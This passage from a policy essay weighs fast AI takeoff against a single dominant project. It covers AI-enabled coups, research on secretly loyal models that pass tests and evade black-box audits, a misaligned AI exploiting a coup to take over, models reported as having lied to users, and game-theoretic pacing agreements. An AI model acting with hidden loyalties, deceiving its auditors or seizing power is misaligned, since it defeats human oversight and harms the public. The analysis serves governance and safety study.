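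The threshold may also be hard to identify. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast a year later, ten times by June 2027 and 50 times by September. There is no day when someone obviously has to decide whether to begin the takeoff. The committee votes in October only because someone leaked the researchers' warning to the press.

A review would also need tests that could distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe fails any given test 20% of the time. It would pass three such tests in a row about half the time, while a system with a 10% risk would do so 73% of the time. Three passes would therefore be weak evidence of which system the developer had. Real tests may be better or worse, but Anthropic has said that its own often couldn't show whether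 a model had crossed a danger threshold.

Physicists could calculate what an atomic bomb would do to the air before anyone set one off, because they already had well-tested theories of how nuclei behave. Predicting what a superintelligence will want is harder, because there is no comparable theory.

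## Concentrated power as a cost and as a safety problem

If one project goes through a fast takeoff and gets alignment right, its AI will do what the people in charge want, and nobody else will have an AI that could stop it. In MacAskill's scenario for Forethought, the project could give some of this power back, but only if it chose to.

Critics object to concentrating power in a single project for two reasons. First, they argue that it would be bad even if the AI were perfectly aligned, which is a harm to weigh against any gain in safety. Second, they argue that it makes alignment less likely because fewer outsiders can inspect the systems and report faults, which would make the gain in safety itself smaller.

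### What unchecked power might do to its holder

*AI, centralization, and the One Ring* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) compares a dominant AI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which could give its owner control over the rest of the world. Wise characters refuse the ring because they fear what it would do to them. The essay is deliberately one-sided because people who might gain power have plenty of reasons not to dwell on the dangers. Cotton-Barratt accepts that a single project may be inevitable, or even the best choice available.

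He thinks there is something wrong with a project gaining enough power to take over the world, whatever its intentions. Everyone else would suddenly live at its mercy, and he compares even a kind project to a slave's benevolent master. He has no such objection to a company that grows rich by selling useful services. An international coalition would be better than a company, but it would still need the consent of ordinary citizens. A fast takeoff makes this problem worse because that consent would be hard to get early on.

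Cotton-Barratt also offers an explanation of why power corrupts. People reward each other's good behaviour and punish bad behaviour, and over time this shapes what they want. Someone powerful enough can ignore this pressure, and also hears less criticism. People willing to act unethically may also be more likely to reach the top. He doubts that anyone would happily hand control of the universe to an AI built by known methods, and thinks people should be just as reluctant to hand it to a human.

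It is hard to predict how badly a single ruler would behave. Seth Herd and the forum user cousin_it argued about this in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few* (2026). Herd thinks most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others, so a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would probably make life good for everyone, since doing so would require almost no sacrifice. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but says such people are overrepresented in positions of power. If they were ten times as common at the top, there would be up to a 10% chance that a single ruler was sadistic.

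Cousin_it expects the elite to mistreat everyone else. Another participant pointed out that things could go badly even under a ruler who isn't cruel. Moral progress often comes from hardship, and someone whose every wish came true might never feel the need to change. A ruler might also ask the AI to alter their mind in some unwise way, after which they would never want to reconsider.

Herd still thinks putting one person in charge would be less risky than giving everybody an AI that could take over the world. He and cousin_it agree that doing neither would be better.

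### How a small group could seize power

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the usual ways of correcting abuses would fail. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) offer an explanation in *AI-enabled coups*. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs the help of many people, including soldiers and officials, and enough of them can stop a coup by refusing. Advanced AI could remove this check in three ways:

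- Political or military leaders replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them.
- The head of an AI project secretly builds loyalty to themselves into systems that other people use. Military robots might pass every security test, then carry out a coup once the army has deployed them.
- A few people keep the best models for themselves, and use superhuman skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design to gain power until they can take over.

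The same reasoning applies within a company. *The main impact from automated AI production concentration* notes that a more automated firm may be easier to seize, because employees can obstruct a takeover only while the firm needs them. A fast takeoff driven by AI systems doing research would make the human staff less necessary just as the project became most worth seizing.

Secret loyalties have attracted the most technical research. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to its operators, auditors or users. The actor could be a company executive or a hostile state. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how such loyalties vary in when the model acts and what it does. A model might respond only to a specific trigger,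 or it might continuously assess whether it has an opportunity to act. It might then perform one prearranged action or choose how to help.

According to Kwon and colleagues, developers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and these loyalties can evade black-box audits, in which the auditor sees only a model's answers. They also cite a leading model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This shows that a widely used model can favour one person's opinions, though it doesn't prove a deliberate secret loyalty.

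A model needs far more capability to stage a coup than to slant an answer. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, one of which is that the person the AI serves can actually train it to be loyal. The danger can also come from outside the AI's developer, because a foreign state that subverted a widely used American model could gain great influence without the United States noticing. If every government department and company used models from one project, a single subversion of this kind would reach all of them.

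### Whether concentration also hides faults

If one project has all the leading models, most people with the skill to check them either work for the project or have no access. Competing projects have the expertise and a reason to expose one another's mistakes. Suppose a model has a hidden fault that any one team of experts has a 20% chance of finding. If five teams investigate independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

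A model with a secret loyalty, like one with ordinary misalignment, may behave well during tests while pursuing something else. But a secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, so auditors can list the likely beneficiaries and check whether the model treats them differently. Kwon and colleagues think this gives defenders a starting point that they lack with misalignment in general.

The two dangers may also occur together. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they couldn't easily have people control it while carrying out their plan. An honest project with the same AI might notice that something was wrong. A coup could therefore end with an AI in charge, even where people would otherwise have kept control.

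But having more projects doesn't guarantee better inspection. Rivals and customers can usually see only the answers a model gives, and secret loyalties can already evade audits that rely on answers alone. The 67% figure means little unless the five teams have access to the model's internal workings. Competition could also weaken inspection, because a chief executive in a fierce race has an excuse to skip checks that might reveal a secret loyalty.

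Customers don't reliably punish faults either. In the comments on the forum version of Davidson and Hadshar's paper on a single western project, one reader recalled that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many people, including the reader, had switched to them because they were more capable. The same reader guessed that fewer than 500 people could check a technical argument that one company's AI was aligned and another's wasn't. One of the paper's authors suggested in reply that the public could rely on a regulator's judgement.

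A regulator could also inspect a single project. The second objection is therefore strongest against a secretive project that examines itself, and much weaker if independent experts can study the models and publish their findings. A fast takeoff would leave those experts very little time, however much access they had.

### The case against a single western project

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar weigh the dangers of concentrated power against the possible benefits in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They compare several western projects with a single one, formed either by merging them all or by shutting down all but the leader. The American government would have to be heavily involved in either case. By "western" they mostly mean American, because they expect AGI too soon for developers outside the United States and China to catch up.

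Merging the projects would remove competition between western companies, though teams inside the new project might still compete. It would also remove some useful rivalry, since companies may publish safety research or examine one another's systems to look more responsible. Davidson and Hadshar think government regulation could prevent much of the harmful racing without a merger, so the benefit of merging might be modest.

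Merging western AI projects could ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling every western company's computing power might speed up the American project, and a bigger lead would leave more time to pause before superintelligence. But China could respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be slow and bureaucratic. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause, however large the lead.

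Some readers considered the slowness of bureaucracy an advantage because it would leave more time for alignment research. One author replied that bureaucracy also makes people less competent, and that good decisions about AI risk would matter more than a general slowdown.

Security is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer security systems to protect, more money and closer government support. But it would also be a more tempting target, and it might not be small. In one of the paper's examples, three laboratories with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000, which more than triples the number of people a spy could recruit.

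A commenter argued the opposite with another example. If attackers have a 50% chance of stealing the models of a single project, they might have a 33% chance against each of three projects if they divide their effort. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. Someone replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, not whether one would be more secure than three. They suggested that the American government could give two to five projects the second-highest level of protection on a standard five-level scale, and perhaps the highest.

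A single project would much more clearly concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the separate projects, and no Western rival to expose its misconduct. It wouldn't need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because the president could focus on one project instead of dividing limited attention among several companies. Davidson and Hadshar think this would make a coup easier, and that a coup during explosive economic growth could lead to a permanent dictatorship. Even without a coup, fewer people would have a say in the future, and humanity would explore fewer ways of living.

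They tentatively conclude that centralising is probably harmful overall, because it would concentrate power without doing much to reduce the risk of AI takeover. But they consider this very uncertain, and they add that no one should be very confident that centralising would be good. Their guess could be wrong if only one project can be made secure, if governments fail to regulate several, or if China doesn't speed up in response. It could also be wrong if centralisation is inevitable, or if people find a reliable way to limit a single project's power.

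They care less about the number of projects than about how well people design and regulate them. A badly run monopoly would be much worse than a well-regulated industry, but a carefully limited single project might be better than a poorly regulated industry. One of them later became more worried about racing, but still thought two projects would probably be better than either one or six.

A critic of the paper objected that every extra project is another chance to build a misaligned AI. One of the authors replied that an extra project might also be run by a responsible developer whose work helps everyone. A careful laboratory might find an alignment method that others could copy, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training creates AI that seeks power. The author thought this benefit would outweigh the added risk for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once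 AI was superhuman and could design weapons capable of ending the world. A fast takeoff would greatly shorten the period in which the benefit is larger.

### When the risk of AI takeover is high

It matters who controls a superintelligence only if people control it at all. Someone who thinks misaligned AI will probably take over might accept a much greater risk of dictatorship to make an AI takeover less likely. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which helps explain their conclusion. They say they haven't modelled the trade-off.

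A rough version is easy to work out. Let m be the chance that AI takes over, and c the chance that a small group seizes permanent power if AI doesn't. The chance of avoiding both is:

(1 − m)(1 − c)

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 5% with several projects and 15% with one. The table gives the highest takeover risk at which the single project would still be the better choice. The last column treats a human dictatorship as half as bad as an AI takeover.

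| Takeover risk with several projects | Highest acceptable takeover risk with one project, if both outcomes are equally bad | Highest acceptable takeover risk with one project, if dictatorship is half as bad |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None is low enough | 5% |
| 20% | 11% | 16% |
| 50% | 44% | 47% |
| 80% | 78% | 79% |

Suppose that AI takeover and dictatorship are equally bad. If the risk of takeover is 10%, a single project wouldn't be worth the extra chance of dictatorship even if it removed the takeover risk completely. If the risk is 50%, the project would only have to lower it by 6 percentage points to be worth it. So two people who disagree only about how hard alignment is could reach opposite conclusions about a single project.

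The result also depends on how bad a dictatorship would be. Someone who agrees with Herd that most rulers would treat people well might consider a dictatorship much less than half as bad as an AI takeover. The formula leaves out the possibility that an attempted coup would help a misaligned AI take over, which would count further against concentrating power.

A high takeover risk doesn't show that a single project would reduce it. In this example from Gan's model, the lone lab's safety advantage over three racing labs more than outweighed the extra danger of dictatorship, but only because the lone lab took nearly six years over the takeoff. A project that rushed through takeoff in a few weeks might concentrate power without making alignment any likelier. In that case, a pessimist about alignment would have no reason to accept the concentration of power.

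### Whether several projects would share power

Three powerful AI companies might not leave everyone else much better off than one would. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, Hadshar described a future in which elections continue and voters are content because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, direct investment and shape what people believe. No coup takes place, and the oligarchs could run different companies.

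Cotton-Barratt thinks having several projects would still help. If they compete to sell AI, the rest of the world gets stronger AI of its own and can demand proof that the systems aren't secretly loyal to their makers. If one project behaves badly, the others can punish it. But he worries that a small number of projects might collude, which would be close to having a single project again.

A fast takeoff could also leave one project dominant without a merger. Davidson and Hadshar take this danger seriously, but don't think one project is bound to win. High training costs would reduce the number of projects, but if the income from AGI were more than twice the cost of training it, a second project could pay for itself even if the two split the income equally.

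Davidson and Hadshar suggest three ways to stop a leader from getting too far ahead. Outsiders could supervise how the leader trains and uses its AI. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The government could also make it sell other projects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. They think such measures could make a decisive lead very unlikely if governments carried them out well.

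These are all government policies too. If a takeoff were fast enough to leave one project far ahead, its rivals wouldn't restrain it for long, even if there had been ten of them at the start. Having several projects would then be better than having one only for as long as governments could keep them close in capability.

### Whether laws could restrain a single project

Defenders of a single project can reply that whether its power goes unchecked depends on how the project is designed. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes how the American government could reduce the risks of centralising AGI development, without taking a position on whether it should centralise.

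Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject important decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI more permissions. Before each new stage, the project would need to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Auditors would examine how it managed risks, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe. Either the technical staff or the leadership could trigger an emergency pause. The project would also prepare for an attempt by insiders to seize power.

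Staff who saw something dangerous would have several ways to report it. Dissenters could stay anonymous and have a representative argue their case, and the law would protect whistleblowers. Urgent warnings could go to senior officials through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

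Davidson and Hadshar suggest limiting what the project may do. It could carry out only the initial training and safety tests, while many private companies adapted its models and competed to sell them. The law could also stop it from making money, buying advertising, investing in the media or lobbying politicians. Its controllers would still have the world's best AI, but fewer legal ways to use it to gain influence.

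But all these limits are "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A company with competitors loses customers if it refuses to sell its best model, while a monopoly loses nothing unless somebody enforces the rule. Davidson and Hadshar ask what would stop the project from ignoring its limits once it had enormous power, and say they haven't seen a convincing answer.

AI policies have already proved easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order made companies report safety tests of their most powerful models to the government, and it lasted until January 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. An Act of Congress is harder to reverse than either, but the board would also need independent members and some way to enforce its decisions. If the president could replace its members at will, or the project's AI ran the computers the board relied on, the board might have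 little power in practice, whatever its legal authority.

Speed makes supervision even harder. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends regular reports, perhaps every quarter, and additional ones whenever effective computing power rises by a set amount. A three-week takeoff could begin and end between two quarterly reports. If effective computing power rose a hundredfold in those three weeks and each doubling required a report, the board would get one about every three days. To study them properly, it would have to halt the project repeatedly, which would slow the takeoff.

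Limits would be harder to abandon if they gave outsiders something the project couldn't take back. The project could switch off a company's online access, but it couldn't easily recall weights the company had copied. However, if capability doubled every week, weights a month old would be badly out of date. Handing over weights also gives thieves more places to steal them from, which reduces the security that a single project was meant to provide.

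Strong checks could also weaken the argument for having a single project. The fourth premise requires a leader that can stop others from building misaligned systems. If courts, a board and several companies can block the leader, it is less able to seize power but may also be unable to act against a foreign rival in time. Congress could authorise specific measures in advance, such as disabling a data centre that was training a dangerous AI. The controllers could then legally use force, and the board would have to judge within days whether they were telling the truth about the threat.

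## Whether one project's benefits require speed

Most of the benefits cited in the case for a fast takeoff come from having few competitors. A project with nobody close behind has less reason to skimp on safety, whether its takeoff lasts three weeks or six years. The chance that somebody wrongly releases a dangerous system rises with the number of developers, however fast they move. In Gan's model, the lone lab was much safer than three racing labs because it slowed down.

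A fast takeoff can widen the gap between a leader and its rivals, as long as the leader's own work is causing the speed. It also shortens the period when AI is dangerous but can't yet protect people. Shortening that period would help regardless of how many projects there were, but the wider gap matters only as a way of ending up with a single project. If governments or companies could limit competition by merging projects or agreeing on a pace, they would keep most of the benefits of a single project and still have years to find and correct mistakes.

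### The case that coordination would fail

A defender of speed has to argue that such coordination is out of reach or wouldn't last, and there is a good case for this. An agreement to go slowly has to last through a slow takeoff, while the leader in a three-week takeoff only has to stay ahead for three weeks. An agreement with a 15% chance of collapsing each year has a 38% chance of lasting six years. It would also probably collapse at the worst moment, when several developers were close to superintelligence and each suspected the others of cheating.

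Some people who want to slow AI down accept part of this. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which 1,386 of them had signed by September. The letter, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone, and a lack of tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build those tools, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and calls a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

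It may also get easier to cheat on a treaty that caps the computing power in any one training run and has inspectors track AI chips. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that these include models that advanced the state of the art. A treaty limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have covered them. If training keeps needing less computing power, a slow takeoff gives more developers time to reach the frontier, and all of them would have to join the treaty, while a leader that pulls ahead through speed doesn't need their agreement.

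How much weight this deserves depends on how dangerous the fast takeoff would be. Suppose it carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, a slow takeoff under a lasting agreement carries 10%, and an agreement that collapses into a late race carries 60%. The agreement is then safer if its chance of lasting exceeds 40%. The six-year agreement's chance is slightly too low, at 38%. If three years were enough to make AI equally safe, the agreement would have a 61% chance of lasting that long, well above the 40% required. But if the fast takeoff carried only a 20% risk, an agreement would need more than an 80% chance of lasting to be safer.

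The defender also compares an agreement that might fail with a fast takeoff that goes as planned. No government or company can bring about a fast takeoff with one winner just by deciding to, because the speed of takeoff depends largely on how the technology turns out. Even an agreement that collapses after two years leaves two years of safety research.

### A single project that takes its time

One way to remove competition is to put the most dangerous part of the work in a single organisation. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that one body do all the pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. It would also test for catastrophic risks and do whatever further training those jobs require, such as building AI agents to help with its research. Nobody else would be allowed to increase the computing power used for pretraining.

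More than five private companies build products on the central body's models and test each use for safety. With no western rival in pretraining, the central body could spend a year studying one model before starting the next.

The design's weak point is that companies can make a model much more capable after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured how fast open-weight models improved when the quality of their pretraining stayed the same. Their scores on Epoch AI's capability index still rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, the companies could keep racing, with their models improving about half as fast, even if the central body stopped pretraining altogether. A law could also restrict the later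 stages of training, but that would leave the companies with less to offer and give the central body more of the power that the design is meant to limit.

The design also doesn't address competition with China. An international project would, but the United States and China would have to trust it with their most valuable technology. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree to do that with atomic energy in 1946. A merged project would also make abuse of power easier, which makes an agreement between separate developers attractive if it can last.

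### Agreements on pace

The idea of slowing down together isn't new. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together when one fails. It became a prominent proposal within the industry in September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for slowing AI development enough for safety research and institutions to catch up, and proposed three steps:

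- Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI.
- The United States would work with China on AI safety while keeping its controls on chip exports.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the established companies from competition.

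The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed later that month, covers only part of this, since it includes safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. Amodei writes that it recommends something similar to his outside evaluators, and Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

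On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait before using a new model to help build better ones. This would slow recursive self-improvement (AI doing the research that produces better AI). He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Anthropic will start with 14 days for each model that advances the frontier, and the wait could get longer (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company needed time to improve its security and the quality of the model's alignment (Landymore, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, 2026).

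These delays are real but small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days in total, while a 90-day legal wait for each would add about a year and a half.

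Amodei also thinks a company can raise industry standards more effectively if it is in the lead, though he admits that staying ahead speeds up the field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore racing towards superintelligence to set a good example. He thinks this is not worthwhile if even the best current safety practices are inadequate, especially since Amodei accepts that a company can also set an example from second place.

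OpenAI published its own proposal hours after Amodei's. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, calls for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the proposal's warning that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond human understanding. OpenAI isn't asking for a single project, and says competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

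Pachocki suggested that each developer adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Limits that can always rise may not constrain developers much. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, calls this kind of limit a fancy way of saying there are no limits. How much the limits constrain developers depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough.

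In a reply for Anthropic on 4 December, Kaplan offered to work on shared measures and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But Kaplan objected to basing a limit on loss, because developers could easily game it and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which loss doesn't measure. If Ivanov's figures apply to the leading models, capping loss would at most halve the speed of progress, so a takeoff that would have lasted 18 months might last up to three years. That would still add a lot of time for safety research, but it would be far from stopping progress.

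### When two rivals would hold back

None of these proposals yet binds a company that changes its mind. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

In the model, each firm can change its speed of development at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. Both firms are safe while their AI stays at or below the threshold. Once the leader's AI goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. As the leader gets further above the threshold, this risk usually rises and never falls.

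The firms can hold back by following a few rules. The firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader develops at full speed until it is a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up. When both firms are level with the threshold, they advance together at speed g and face no risk.

Whether this can last depends on how much danger racing would bring. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it shrinks with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold equally profitable. It has two important cutoffs:

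- Below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing can't last. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by this amount than if both pace, and that outweighs the danger.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing can last and endless racing can't, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

When the effective hazard is between the cutoffs, the firms might pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Two firms that start level at the threshold can expect about 16% more profit if both pace than if both race. But a firm slightly ahead of a rival that never slows down would lose about 1.5% by slowing first. Both firms could therefore race even though they would prefer to pace together.

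A fast takeoff makes pacing harder in two ways. If AI is already far above the safety threshold, the firms lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they keep racing. Faster development also increases the reward for racing. If the firms could develop five times as fast and safety research didn't speed up, the lowest constant hazard at which pacing could last would rise from 0.5 to 4.5.

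### Why hidden progress undermines restraint

In the model so far, the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's work stays hidden until it deploys the result after a fixed lag, so a firm can race in secret throughout the lag. Its rival starts racing only after finding out, too late to catch up, and the firm that cheated earns higher profits until disaster occurs.

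The table applies their formula to the same example, with a constant hazard and their discount rate of 3. It shows how long progress can stay hidden before cheating becomes worthwhile.

| Hazard from racing | Can pacing last? | Longest lag that pacing can survive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | No | None |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | Yes | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Yes | Any length |

If one unit of time were a year, pacing could continue despite up to about seven months of secrecy at a hazard of 0.9, but only about one month at 0.6. The numbers are illustrative, but they show that firms need to see much more of each other's work when they think racing is only moderately dangerous.

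Developers hide their progress for months. The Anthropic figures that Kaplan published included three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, so the August model had been hidden from competitors for at least three months. According to 机器之心, the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best public Claude model.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing their internal progress, for example by letting an organisation such as METR place evaluators inside the company. Amodei's first step would do much the same. Pachocki had a similar aim when he published OpenAI's loss record, which he hoped would help build "a shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts" (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

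Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this kind of openness can make a close race more dangerous. In their model, each state chooses a safety level only once, so a state that sees a close rival can only cut corners to beat it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the firms keep watching and responding to each other, so each can hold back on condition that the other does. Openness is therefore more likely to help if developers have already agreed how to respond to what they see.

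The model leaves out an important possibility, which is that one firm could win outright. The threat of a future race deters cheating only if the rival will still be able to race when it discovers the cheating. If a few weeks of secret development could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, its rival would have no chance to respond. An agreement on pace would then need inspectors who could detect cheating within days. This possibility is the best support for the defender's claim that agreements won't last, but it applies mainly if takeoff can be very fast.

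### Starting early and going slowly

If agreements are easier among a few, it might be safer to reach AGI soon, before there are many developers. Altman wrote in 2023 that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. Supporters of this view pointed out that only a handful of laboratories, all Western, were then at the frontier, and that most accepted that AI could be dangerous. Training also took so much computing power that it was obvious who was doing it.

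Their other main argument is that if developers hold back for years while chips improve and accumulate, they create a surplus of hardware, which Bostrom thought could make a takeoff faster. Moving sooner would use the hardware as it became available. That could be worth doing even if it brought AGI closer, because a month spent studying a nearly superhuman system may teach safety researchers more than a month studying a weak one.

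OpenAI's recent acceleration may be a small example of an accidental delay leading to a faster jump later, if gw is right that it came from working through a backlog. Any agreement on pace would have to be designed so that companies didn't build up a similar backlog to use when it ended.

But starting early doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. If the technology allows a fast one anyway, moving sooner only leaves less time to prepare. A company that builds AI also has an obvious interest in believing that building it quickly is the safe thing to do.

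As of late 2026, some of the conditions the argument relies on have weakened. At least twelve developers have published safety policies, and China's best open-weight model is about three months behind the leading American one. McCandlish's figures suggest a developer can now reach the frontier with less computing power than many people assumed, which makes it harder to tell which developers are close to it.

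American companies still build the strongest models, and *America First* argues that the United States is the only country that can produce a frontier model, so it might be able to slow progress without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic also thinks democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project suggests starting with American regulation and then trying to extend it to other countries. The group expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from.

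How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. If Chinese developers could keep up their pace without those models, a three-month pause would use up the visible lead. Anthropic's six-week delay fits within that lead, but a takeoff as slow as the 69-month one by Gan's lone lab would require China's cooperation or some way to stop China from catching up.
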